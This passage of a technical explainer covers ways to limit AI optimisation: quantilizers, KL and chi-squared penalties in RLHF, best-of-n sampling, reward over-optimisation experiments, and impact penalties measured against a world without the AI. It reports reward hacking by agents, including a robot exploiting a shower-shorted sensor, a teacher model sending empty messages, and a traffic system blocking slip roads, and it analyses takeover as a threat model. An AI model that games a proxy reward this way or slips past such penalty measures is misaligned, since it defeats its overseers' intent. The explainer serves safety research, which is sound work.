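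Taylor answered the worry that a limited agent might build a maximiser to do its work by arguing that a quantilizer will rarely do this if people rarely do it. This again depends on the base policy, and engineers often build optimising software. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds a new agent. If one ordinary action in a thousand hands the task to a strong optimiser, and those actions score well, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 could hand over the task a tenth of the time.

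Building a quantilizer for a realistic task is also difficult. Drawing many samples works when q is moderate, but a q of one in a billion would require billions of draws for each decision. Designers could instead train one network to act and another to detect actions that look unlike the base policy's. The guarantee would then depend on how well the second network detects them. One reply in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem. *Quantilization*, a LessWrong reference page, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

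### Quantilising under a corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to apply the idea to learning agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour brings the most reward. Everitt and colleagues considered agents that see a false reward in some states of their world. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The robot cannot tell from the reward alone whether standing in the shower really deserves that reading or the sensor is broken.

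Their quantilising agent first explores every state. It then picks at random among the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, goes there and stays. The method uses no human base policy. It relies on genuinely good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a share ε of all states is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are plentiful, with at least a share 1 − δ of all states scoring δ or more. An agent that chooses at random among states whose observed reward meets the threshold δ then picks a corrupt state with probability at most ε/(1 − δ), and otherwise earns at least δ. The best threshold is 1 − √ε, which gives an average true reward of at least (1 − √ε)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97, and the agent falls short of a perfectly informed one by at most about 0.06 per step. Under the same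 assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can miss nearly all the available reward.

They tested the idea in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. Between one and four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the quantilising agent with Q-learning, a standard method that mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with a softmax version, which chooses at random but favours actions with higher estimates. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. The table gives the average true reward, and its last row gives the calculated reward for drawing evenly from the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

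| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even draw (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, but the problem was not visible in its observed reward of about 0.92. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilising agent did far better and came close to the calculated value. Its results varied widely between runs, as expected of an agent that settles on either a good tile or a worthless one.

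The results with one goal tile are harder to explain. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so each should have left the agent the same two tiles to choose from. Yet its average reward fell from 0.378 to 0.049 as the threshold rose, which suggests that it did not choose the two tiles with equal probability. The grid also had far fewer good tiles than the theorem assumes, so the experiment does not test the formal bound.

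Everitt and colleagues also showed that adding randomness in the wrong place achieves little. If a hundred actions lead to the corrupt state and only one leads to a good state, an agent that picks actions at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies can fail for the same reason, since many of them may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. The general version of their agent ensures that the policies it samples get their reward from different states, but they describe it as impractical because it needs too much data, memory and computing.

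They speculated that quantilising could help in a boat-racing game where a trained agent had learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantilising agent could give up about 20% of its score and choose among a large range of winning policies. This would work less well if the faulty behaviour scored far above everything else and there were many ways to do it.

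### Whether the safety is worth the lost performance

A quantilizer gives up some performance in return for its guarantee, so developers may prefer to let a system optimise fully and rely on other safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes such safeguards. The AI system would help people oversee its work, for instance by having two copies show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers, and developers would train the system with that oversight. Monitoring and computer security would serve as a second line of defence in case the training fails.

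The agenda concerns systems that choose actions for reasons people would not understand without help. A quantilizer based on human behaviour would seldom take such actions, so it would lose much of what makes these systems valuable. The loss is tiny in the spam example, because a good ordinary solution leaves only three messages a day. On a hard research problem, the quantilizer could lose almost all of the benefit.

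Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, argue for limited optimisation because they doubt that training can be accurate enough. In their model, an AI can pass a very strict test of agreement with human values and still bring about the worst outcome once it optimises hard enough. They suggest that quantilizers might help, since people might find such systems easier to redirect after discovering a mistake in the values. They did not test a quantilizer, and their proofs show that catastrophic cases exist but not how likely training is to produce one.

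Taylor's bound gives their suggestion some support. Suppose a test shows that an AI's values differ seriously from people's on at most 1 in 100,000 of the options sampled. A maximiser may choose one of those options, however rare they are. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 that uses the test's sampling distribution as its base policy has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing one at each decision. The test can therefore give useful assurance about a quantilizer even if it gives none about a maximiser, provided that the options tested resemble those the AI will face in use.

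For routine work that people already do safely, a quantilizer gives up little performance, and its guarantee does not require anyone to recognise a harmful plan. Full optimisation makes more sense for work that needs plans no person would produce, provided that other safeguards are reliable. Much of the demand for advanced AI is for work of this kind, and a developer who limits optimisation there may lose out to one who does not.

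## Keeping a trained language model close to its starting point

Developers of language models already keep their systems close to a base policy, although with a looser limit than a quantilizer's. They apply this limit during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which takes a model that has learned to predict text and teaches it to give answers people prefer. People compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then makes the language model more likely to give replies that the reward model scores highly.

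The reward model is a proxy, and enough training against it produces nonsense that scores well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that all the leading language models of the time had been trained this way.

### The penalty and its coefficient

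Let π₀ be the base policy, here the model before this stage of training, and π the policy that training produces. The aim is to maximise

average reward under π − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the replies y that π gives, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of y under the two policies. It is zero if the policies are identical. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient β is the number of points of reward subtracted for each nat.

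The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every reply. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra point of reward multiplies a reply's odds by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and 55 when β is 0.25.

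Suppose a base model gives an adequate reply 89.9% of the time, a good one 10% of the time, and a long, flattering, empty one 0.1% of the time. The replies' true values are 1, 2 and 0. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the empty reply a 4.

| β | Adequate | Good | Empty | Average score | Average true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
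| 2 | 84.1% | 15.4% | 0.4% | 1.17 | 1.15 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 75.5% | 22.8% | 1.7% | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 44.0% | 36.2% | 19.8% | 1.95 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.2% | 3.92 | 0.07 | 6.55 |

Optimising the model slightly for a higher score improves its replies, because the starting model gives good replies far more often than empty ones. The score keeps rising with further optimisation, but strong optimisation ruins the replies.

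*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which replies are wanted. On this reading, the target of training is a distribution of replies rather than the single highest-scoring one. The prior protects against the empty reply only to the extent that the base model assigns it a low probability, and a large enough error in the reward can outweigh any prior.

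### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

A reply can win only if it is among the n drawn, so best-of-n makes no reply more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. This is the same cap as a quantilizer's with q equal to 1/n. The KL divergence, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate it, is

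KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose the base model's possible replies are ranked by score, and x is a reply's position from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n draws has density n·xⁿ⁻¹ at x, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected replies gives the formula. The values are 0.19 nats for the best of 2, 1.4 for the best of 10, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

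The calculation assumes that no two replies tie. If the base model gave the same reply every time, picking the best of a hundred copies would change nothing and the true KL would be zero.

### Why a small KL can hide a large risk

The KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while one probability grows enormously. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million under the base policy, and training raises it to one in a hundred while leaving the relative odds of everything else alone. The KL is

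0.01 × log(10,000) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

This is less than half the KL divergence of best-of-2 sampling, which can at most double the probability of anything. By this measure, the policy that has made a disaster 10,000 times as likely is closer to the base policy than best-of-2 sampling is.

Larger KL budgets allow much worse outcomes. At 9.2 nats, a quantilizer can raise the probability of the one-in-a-million event to at most 1%, but a policy limited only by its KL divergence could raise it to about 71%.

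A finite KL limit still rules out any action to which the base policy gives a probability of exactly zero. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation distance, one alternative, does not rule out such actions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. An optimiser under this limit will add probability only to actions that are optimal for its flawed goal, including ones the base policy never takes.

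### Over-optimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a language model moves away from its starting point. Asking people to judge enough replies would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They kept a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

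The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL, they fitted one curve to best-of-n sampling and another to reinforcement learning:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. On the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the peak's KL. On the reinforcement learning curve, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL.

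Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000, and its prediction held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10 nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and so withstood more optimisation. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL.

For a given KL, training with the widely used KL penalty reached a higher proxy score but no measurably higher gold score. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL, much as stopping sooner would have. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings, and left the penalty out of all their other reinforcement learning runs. If the result holds generally, a developer who can check true quality during training loses little by dropping the penalty and stopping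 when quality peaks.

They also found that KL is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods. Reinforcement learning increased KL far more than best-of-n did for a similar change in scores, and it peaked at a higher gold score. Some changes to a model, such as a new habit of phrasing, increase KL without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can transform behaviour while adding little KL. So a limit of 10 nats could be much stricter for one training method than for another.

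Later experiments found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL. A correction that discouraged long replies did not remove the decline in quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their new formula, which accounts for how much comparison data the proxy learned from, explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

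The 2022 and 2026 experiments used a reward model as the judge, so they measured the gap between two models and left out the gap between the judge and what people want. Gao and colleagues added that their systems were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

### Rare and enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty can protect against errors of any size. They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The answer depends on whether the reward's tail, its distribution at very high values, is heavy or light. A tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a.

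Their theorem assumes that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite average under the base policy. For any target M, however high, and any KL limit ε, however small, some policy then has an average proxy reward above M and a KL below ε. If the true value is light-tailed, its average under such policies approaches the base policy's as ε shrinks. The model would then earn a very high proxy reward while being about as useful as before.

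The proof builds such a policy by taking all replies that score above some t and raising their combined probability to c/t. Because these replies all score above t, the average reward rises by about c or more. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and the aim is to add 10 points to the average. With t at 10,000, the policy raises a one-in-a-trillion chance to one in a thousand, and its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.02 nats. With t at a million, the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, so that the chance of a score above t was e^(−t), the same construction would give a divergence of about 10 nats at either value of t.

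The formula for the best policy also fails when the tail is heavy. The sum that defines Z is then infinite for every value of β, so there is no best policy and the penalised score can rise without limit.

The theorem shows that bad policies with a small KL exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL would grow during training, which might still produce real improvements. Capping the reward removes the problem but can create another. For example, capping a trading system's rewards removes its incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

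If the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the average true value without limit. Independence is a strong condition, and it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. Suppose the reward model scores excellent and terrible replies perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Nearly all the highest scores may then go to mediocre replies that it overrates.

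Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed.

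Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would move the chat model about 13 nats from its starting point, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about Starling, although the researchers could search only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

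It also does not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, since light-tailed, independent errors should not cause one. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, and that whatever earns a reply an undeserved high score also tends to make the reply worse.

### When the base policy only predicts a trusted person

A language model's base policy is a prediction of what people would write, and Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent can stay close to a prediction of a trusted person without staying close to the person. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, and a model trained to imitate her gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The imitation is very good, with a KL from person to model of about 0.001 nats. But an agent whose KL is limited relative to the model can take the action half the time with a KL of only 2.8 nats, even though its KL relative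 to the person is infinite.

A good imitator has reason to leave such probabilities above zero. In a situation unlike any in its data, it cannot predict with certainty what the person would do, and it should not rule out simple patterns of behaviour. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of a person's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. The proof goes roughly as follows.

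1. Take any explanation that the imitator considers, and choose an event that has never happened before.
2. Construct a twin that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts that the person will pursue the agent's goal almost perfectly.
3. The twin is longer only by the few instructions that describe the event, the goal and the switch, so the imitator gives it only a little less weight.
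4. No past data can count against the twin, because the two explanations have agreed about everything so far.
5. When the event occurs, the agent can behave as the twin predicts, and the KL cost is small.

If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the twin starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. The agent can then follow the twin for the rest of its existence with a total divergence of at most about 14 nats. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The theorem shows that the agent has an opportunity to pursue its goal almost perfectly, which is dangerous only if the goal is flawed and the agent is capable enough to use that opportunity.

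Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of this in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Mixtral played both a teacher and a student in conversation, and the teacher earned reward when another model rated the student's replies as positive in tone. They limited the teacher's KL over the whole conversation to 10 nats in four runs and 20 nats in three, and discarded one 10-nat run in which the teacher had learned little.

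The trained teacher often sent empty messages, which tended to make the student reply with empty messages too. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few empty messages accounted for most of the KL divergence from the base model. After those, the base model also assigned high probability to more empty messages, so continuing to send them added almost no KL divergence.

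GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the untrained teacher's conversations better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time, and better than the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues point out that a 10-nat limit would let the agent do in every conversation what the base model does in about one in 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a hesitant student with repeated silence.

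Making the conversation longer without raising the total KL limit left empty messages about as frequent at 10 nats and made them more frequent at 20, even though the average KL per token fell. A developer who watched only the KL per token would have thought the longer conversations were safer. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour with little KL divergence, but it does not test the full theorem, which concerns far more capable systems.

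Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy, an imitator that keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behaviour. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person for help. If the correct explanation is in the set, any agent within a given KL divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the person. Nobody yet knows how to build the imitator at a realistic scale, and an agent that relied on it would sometimes have to wait for the person to answer.

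### Penalising large ratios more heavily

The chi-squared divergence, written χ², is much more sensitive than the KL to large increases in probability. It is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the replies that π gives, minus 1. A reply that has become 10,000 times as likely counts as 10,000 in this average and as log(10,000), or about 9, in the KL. The table gives both measures for changes described above.

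| Change | Largest increase in any probability | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 sampling | 2 times | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| One in a million becomes one in a hundred | 10,000 times | 0.08 | 100 |
| One in a trillion becomes one in a thousand | 1 billion times | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |

The two measures rank the changes in opposite orders. A χ² limit also bounds the proxy's average error, as long as the error has a finite variance under the base policy. This rules out the heavy-tail trick in the example above, where the reward has a finite variance.

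Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use χ² to give a guarantee about the true reward. They start from a proxy that has a correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. If everything is in standard deviations, their theorem is

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

For example, suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation with a χ² of 1. The true reward must then rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If χ² were 4 with the same proxy gain, this lower bound would be negative, so the theorem would not guarantee any improvement. Designers also need to estimate r, which they can do only by measuring the true reward on a sample of ordinary behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from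 the same framework and applies robust optimisation, a family of methods that plan for the worst case.

Laidlaw and colleagues make a second change, which matters for systems that act over many steps. Their penalty compares how often two policies end up in each situation, whereas the usual penalty compares the actions they would choose there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step looked similar to it action by action, but over time the patient's blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range.

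They tested both changes in five settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, diabetes treatment, a chatbot, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and an unrestrained system learned to block the slip roads so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with the traffic and diabetes figures in thousands. A single chatbot reply has no later situations to compare, so the last two kinds of penalty do not apply to it separately.

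| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

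All the penalties prevented the worst results. In the diabetes simulation, nearly all the further improvement came from comparing situations, and choosing χ² over KL made little difference. For the chatbot, χ² did slightly better than KL, but the 0.13 gap was smaller than the spread between KL runs. The evidence for comparing situations is therefore stronger than that for replacing KL with χ². The evidence for comparing situations applies most to language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

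These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because each method was run with the coefficient that gave it the highest true reward. A developer who cannot measure the true reward would have to guess the coefficient. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that χ² and the comparison of situations worked well over a wider range of coefficients, which would make a guess less risky.

### How many samples to draw

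Best-of-n sampling becomes less safe as computing gets cheaper, because a developer can easily draw thousands of replies. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far its average result can fall short of a better policy's. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

C/n + ε√n

Here ε is the typical size of the reward model's error on ordinary replies, and C measures how rare the better policy's replies are under the base model. The first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to include a good reply. The second grows because a larger sample is also more likely to include a reply that the reward model badly overrates. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows with √n, so a developer who keeps adding samples there will eventually get worse replies.

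Their alternative, which uses a χ² penalty, gives no weight to replies below a cutoff score and weights the rest in proportion to how far their scores exceed it. This restores a cap on the ratio of a reply's new probability to its original one. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the penalty coefficient is 0.1, no reply becomes more than about ten times as likely as before. A KL penalty with the same coefficient could make a reply up to exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely. Drawing more samples does not weaken the method's guarantee, because it only brings the method closer to its target distribution.

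They compared the two methods with up to 8,192 samples per question, using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. In these tests, a better reward model helped much more than a better penalty. On school mathematics problems, with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single reply, while the χ² method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the χ² method by 12.4%. Many of the differences between the methods were not statistically significant, even though the χ² method used the best of several coefficients.

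Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, keep best-of-n and try to find the right n. They compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. They prove that as n grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. A developer could therefore raise n until the average true reward starts to fall, then stop.

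The theorem is stated for any true reward that is bounded and never negative, but it seems to need a further condition. Suppose a reply's true value is x − x¹⁰ + x¹⁰⁰, where x is its position in the ranking by proxy score. The average true value climbs to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 26, then rises towards 1. A developer who stopped at the first decline would miss the later, higher values. The theorem is more plausible when true quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and then falls.

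Khalaf and colleagues also offer HedgeTune, a procedure that calculates the best setting from a sample of replies with both proxy and true scores. A developer can pay people to supply the true scores for everyday quality. HedgeTune won't work for a harm so rare that it never appears in the sample, because it would choose n as if the harm did not exist. In that case, only best-of-n's cap limits the increase in risk.

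## Penalising change compared with a world without the AI

Keeping an AI close to a base policy requires a trusted model of ordinary behaviour. Designers without one can instead limit the AI's effects, whatever actions produce them. In Armstrong and Levinstein's objective U = u − μR, the penalty R measures how much the world differs from how it would have been without the AI.

The AI should be able to get close to the upper bound on u easily. For example, if u counts paperclips only up to a thousand, an AI with a working factory gains almost nothing by taking over the steel industry.

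### The world in which the AI stays off

The AI has to estimate how the future would go if it had never been switched on. In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, the signal that switches on the AI travels along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X stands for the signal arriving and ¬X for the gas blocking it. The AI estimates the probabilities of future events twice, once given X and once given ¬X, and R measures the difference. The AI will almost certainly be switched on, but the comparison still works because the probability of an event given ¬X does not depend on how likely ¬X is.

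The chance of a blocked signal must be above zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar technique for an AI that only makes predictions. People ask the AI what would happen if its output had no influence on the world, for instance because a program deleted the output immediately. If that scenario contradicts the AI's training data, any probability could appear valid. The gas makes the AI's absence a real possibility, although the AI must use probabilities from before it had any evidence that it was on.

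If the start signal did not arrive, engineers would probably try again. The comparison world would then contain the same AI a few minutes later, so even a takeover might look like a small change. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want the AI to ignore later attempts to start it. They also suggest sealing it in a box, mainly to hide whether it is on. Otherwise people might behave differently just because they knew it was running.

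*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that research on side effects uses baselines such as the world without the AI to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not to judge performance. The baseline therefore need not be a good world. If an asteroid would destroy the Earth without the AI, saving the Earth counts as a huge impact.

### Measuring the difference

The worlds with and without the AI will differ at the level of atoms whatever the AI does, and most of the differences will not matter. Even an important difference should not always count. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. Because he has apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Many other small events could have swung the result, and the AI could not have predicted the effect of the breakfast.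 Their measures therefore compare what the AI can predict about each world.

One proposal is to describe the world by billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these facts agree, a simplification known as coarse-graining. If V is one complete set of values, the penalty is

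R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)|

An AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing many of the facts. The AI only needs to estimate them, so nobody has to measure them, and their definitions can be rough. For example, the closing numbers in Shanghai could be defined as the signal on a certain wire. The facts also don't have to matter in themselves. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that people would consider the disappearance of the moon a huge impact even if they cared only about its effects on other things. But designers must leave out facts tied directly to the AI, such as its own electricity use.

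The formula can miss large changes when the list of facts is long. If the facts behaved like a billion independent coin tosses, each complete set of values would have a probability of one in 2 to the power of a billion. An AI could then change the world completely and have a penalty of almost zero, as long as it left the facts just as unpredictable as before. Adding up the differences over all sets of values and halving the total avoids this, but makes the measure too sensitive. If the AI raised the probability of each fact from 50% to 50.01%, the penalty would be 0.998 out of 1. Both versions also have a maximum of 1, although the framework requires an unlimited penalty, so preventing a takeover depends heavily on μ.

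Designers would also have to choose facts that relate to what people care about. Naiff and Goel repeat an example of Armstrong's in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If change were measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be trivial by comparison.

Another measure replaces the facts with a large set of utility functions, which should cover everything people might care about. For each function u′, the AI compares the expected value in the two worlds:

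R = the largest value of |E(u′ given S and X) − E(u′ given S and ¬X)|

Here S is any set of other facts about the world. Taking these facts into account can reveal effects that cancel out on average. Suppose an action raises u′ by 10 in a wet year and lowers it by 10 in a dry year, and both are equally likely. The action leaves the expected value of u′ unchanged overall, but raises it by 10 when S includes the fact that the year is wet.

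Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that an AI could choose a set likely to include the utility functions humans have or could have, and that designers could add others in case the set has gaps. The functions would need a common scale. Multiplying one by 1,000 does not change how it ranks worlds, but it makes the differences in value between them 1,000 times larger, so that function could determine the penalty on its own.

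An AI's impact might also be low if later observers could not detect that it had ever been on. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, they probably had little effect on the present. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner that tries to work out whether the AI had been on, receiving data about the world 50 years later one piece at a time. They ask what fraction ρ of the data it would need before the evidence favoured one answer by ten to one. An AI that transforms the world leaves traces everywhere, so ρ would be tiny.

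The paper's formula sets R equal to ρ, which is the wrong way round, because it penalises an AI more when it is harder to detect. A penalty of 1/ρ would fit the paper's description better. An AI that the reasoner could detect from a ten-thousandth of the data would then have an R of 10,000, and one that needed half the data would have an R of 2. Even then, the measure would miss harm that leaves no trace, such as pain that nobody records.

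The most abstract proposal compares only the shapes of the two probability distributions, such as their averages, spreads and peaks. Without a powerful AI the future could go in many directions, but an AI that forces it towards one goal would leave fewer possibilities. This method needs no list of facts or values, but it gives designers little idea of what they are comparing. An AI could take over, choose at random among many worlds that all score highly on u, and produce a distribution of roughly the right shape.

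The KL divergence does not work here because any world in which the gas blocked the signal has zero probability given X, which makes the divergence infinite for every plan, including doing nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest trying bounded Bregman divergences, a family of measures that stay finite, but leave open whether these would work. One simple member adds up the squared differences between the two probabilities of each world. Because no world is possible under both distributions, this sum depends only on how concentrated each distribution is, so it is another comparison of shapes.

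### Choosing the weight

Even with a good measure of impact, designers have to choose μ. Suppose the company with the spam problem scales u from 0 to 1. Doing nothing gives a u of 0 and an R of 0, installing a better filter gives a u of 0.6 and an R of 0.1, and taking over the internet gives a u of 1.

If the takeover has an R of 1, it is easy to find a weight that makes the AI choose the filter. The filter beats doing nothing when 0.6 − 0.1μ is above 0, so μ must be below 6. It beats the takeover when 0.6 − 0.1μ is above 1 − μ, so μ must be above about 0.44. But if the measure misses most of the takeover's effects and gives it an R of only 0.15, the filter beats the takeover only when μ is above 8. At those weights the AI prefers to do nothing, so no weight makes it choose the filter.

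| μ | Do nothing | Install filter | Takeover with R = 1 | Takeover with R = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.40 | −9.00 | −0.50 |
| 6.5 | 0 | −0.05 | −5.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.30 | −2.00 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

A weight can select the filter only if the filter's ratio of u to R is higher than the takeover's. The filter's ratio is 6, while the takeover's is 1 in the first case and about 6.7 in the second. The condition also shows why u needs an upper limit. If the takeover had a u of 10 and an R of 1, its ratio would be 10, and again no weight would select the filter.

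A fixed limit on R can work even when no weight does. An AI that maximises u among plans with an R of at most 0.12 would install the filter in both cases. But the designers would have to know to set the limit between 0.1 and 0.15, which may be as hard as choosing a weight.

Designers could start with a μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designers might take a million steps through the range where nothing happens, then pass straight into the dangerous range on the next step. In the second case above, this happens when μ falls below about 6.7. Naiff and Goel add that people might not notice they had left the safe range, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that they do not.

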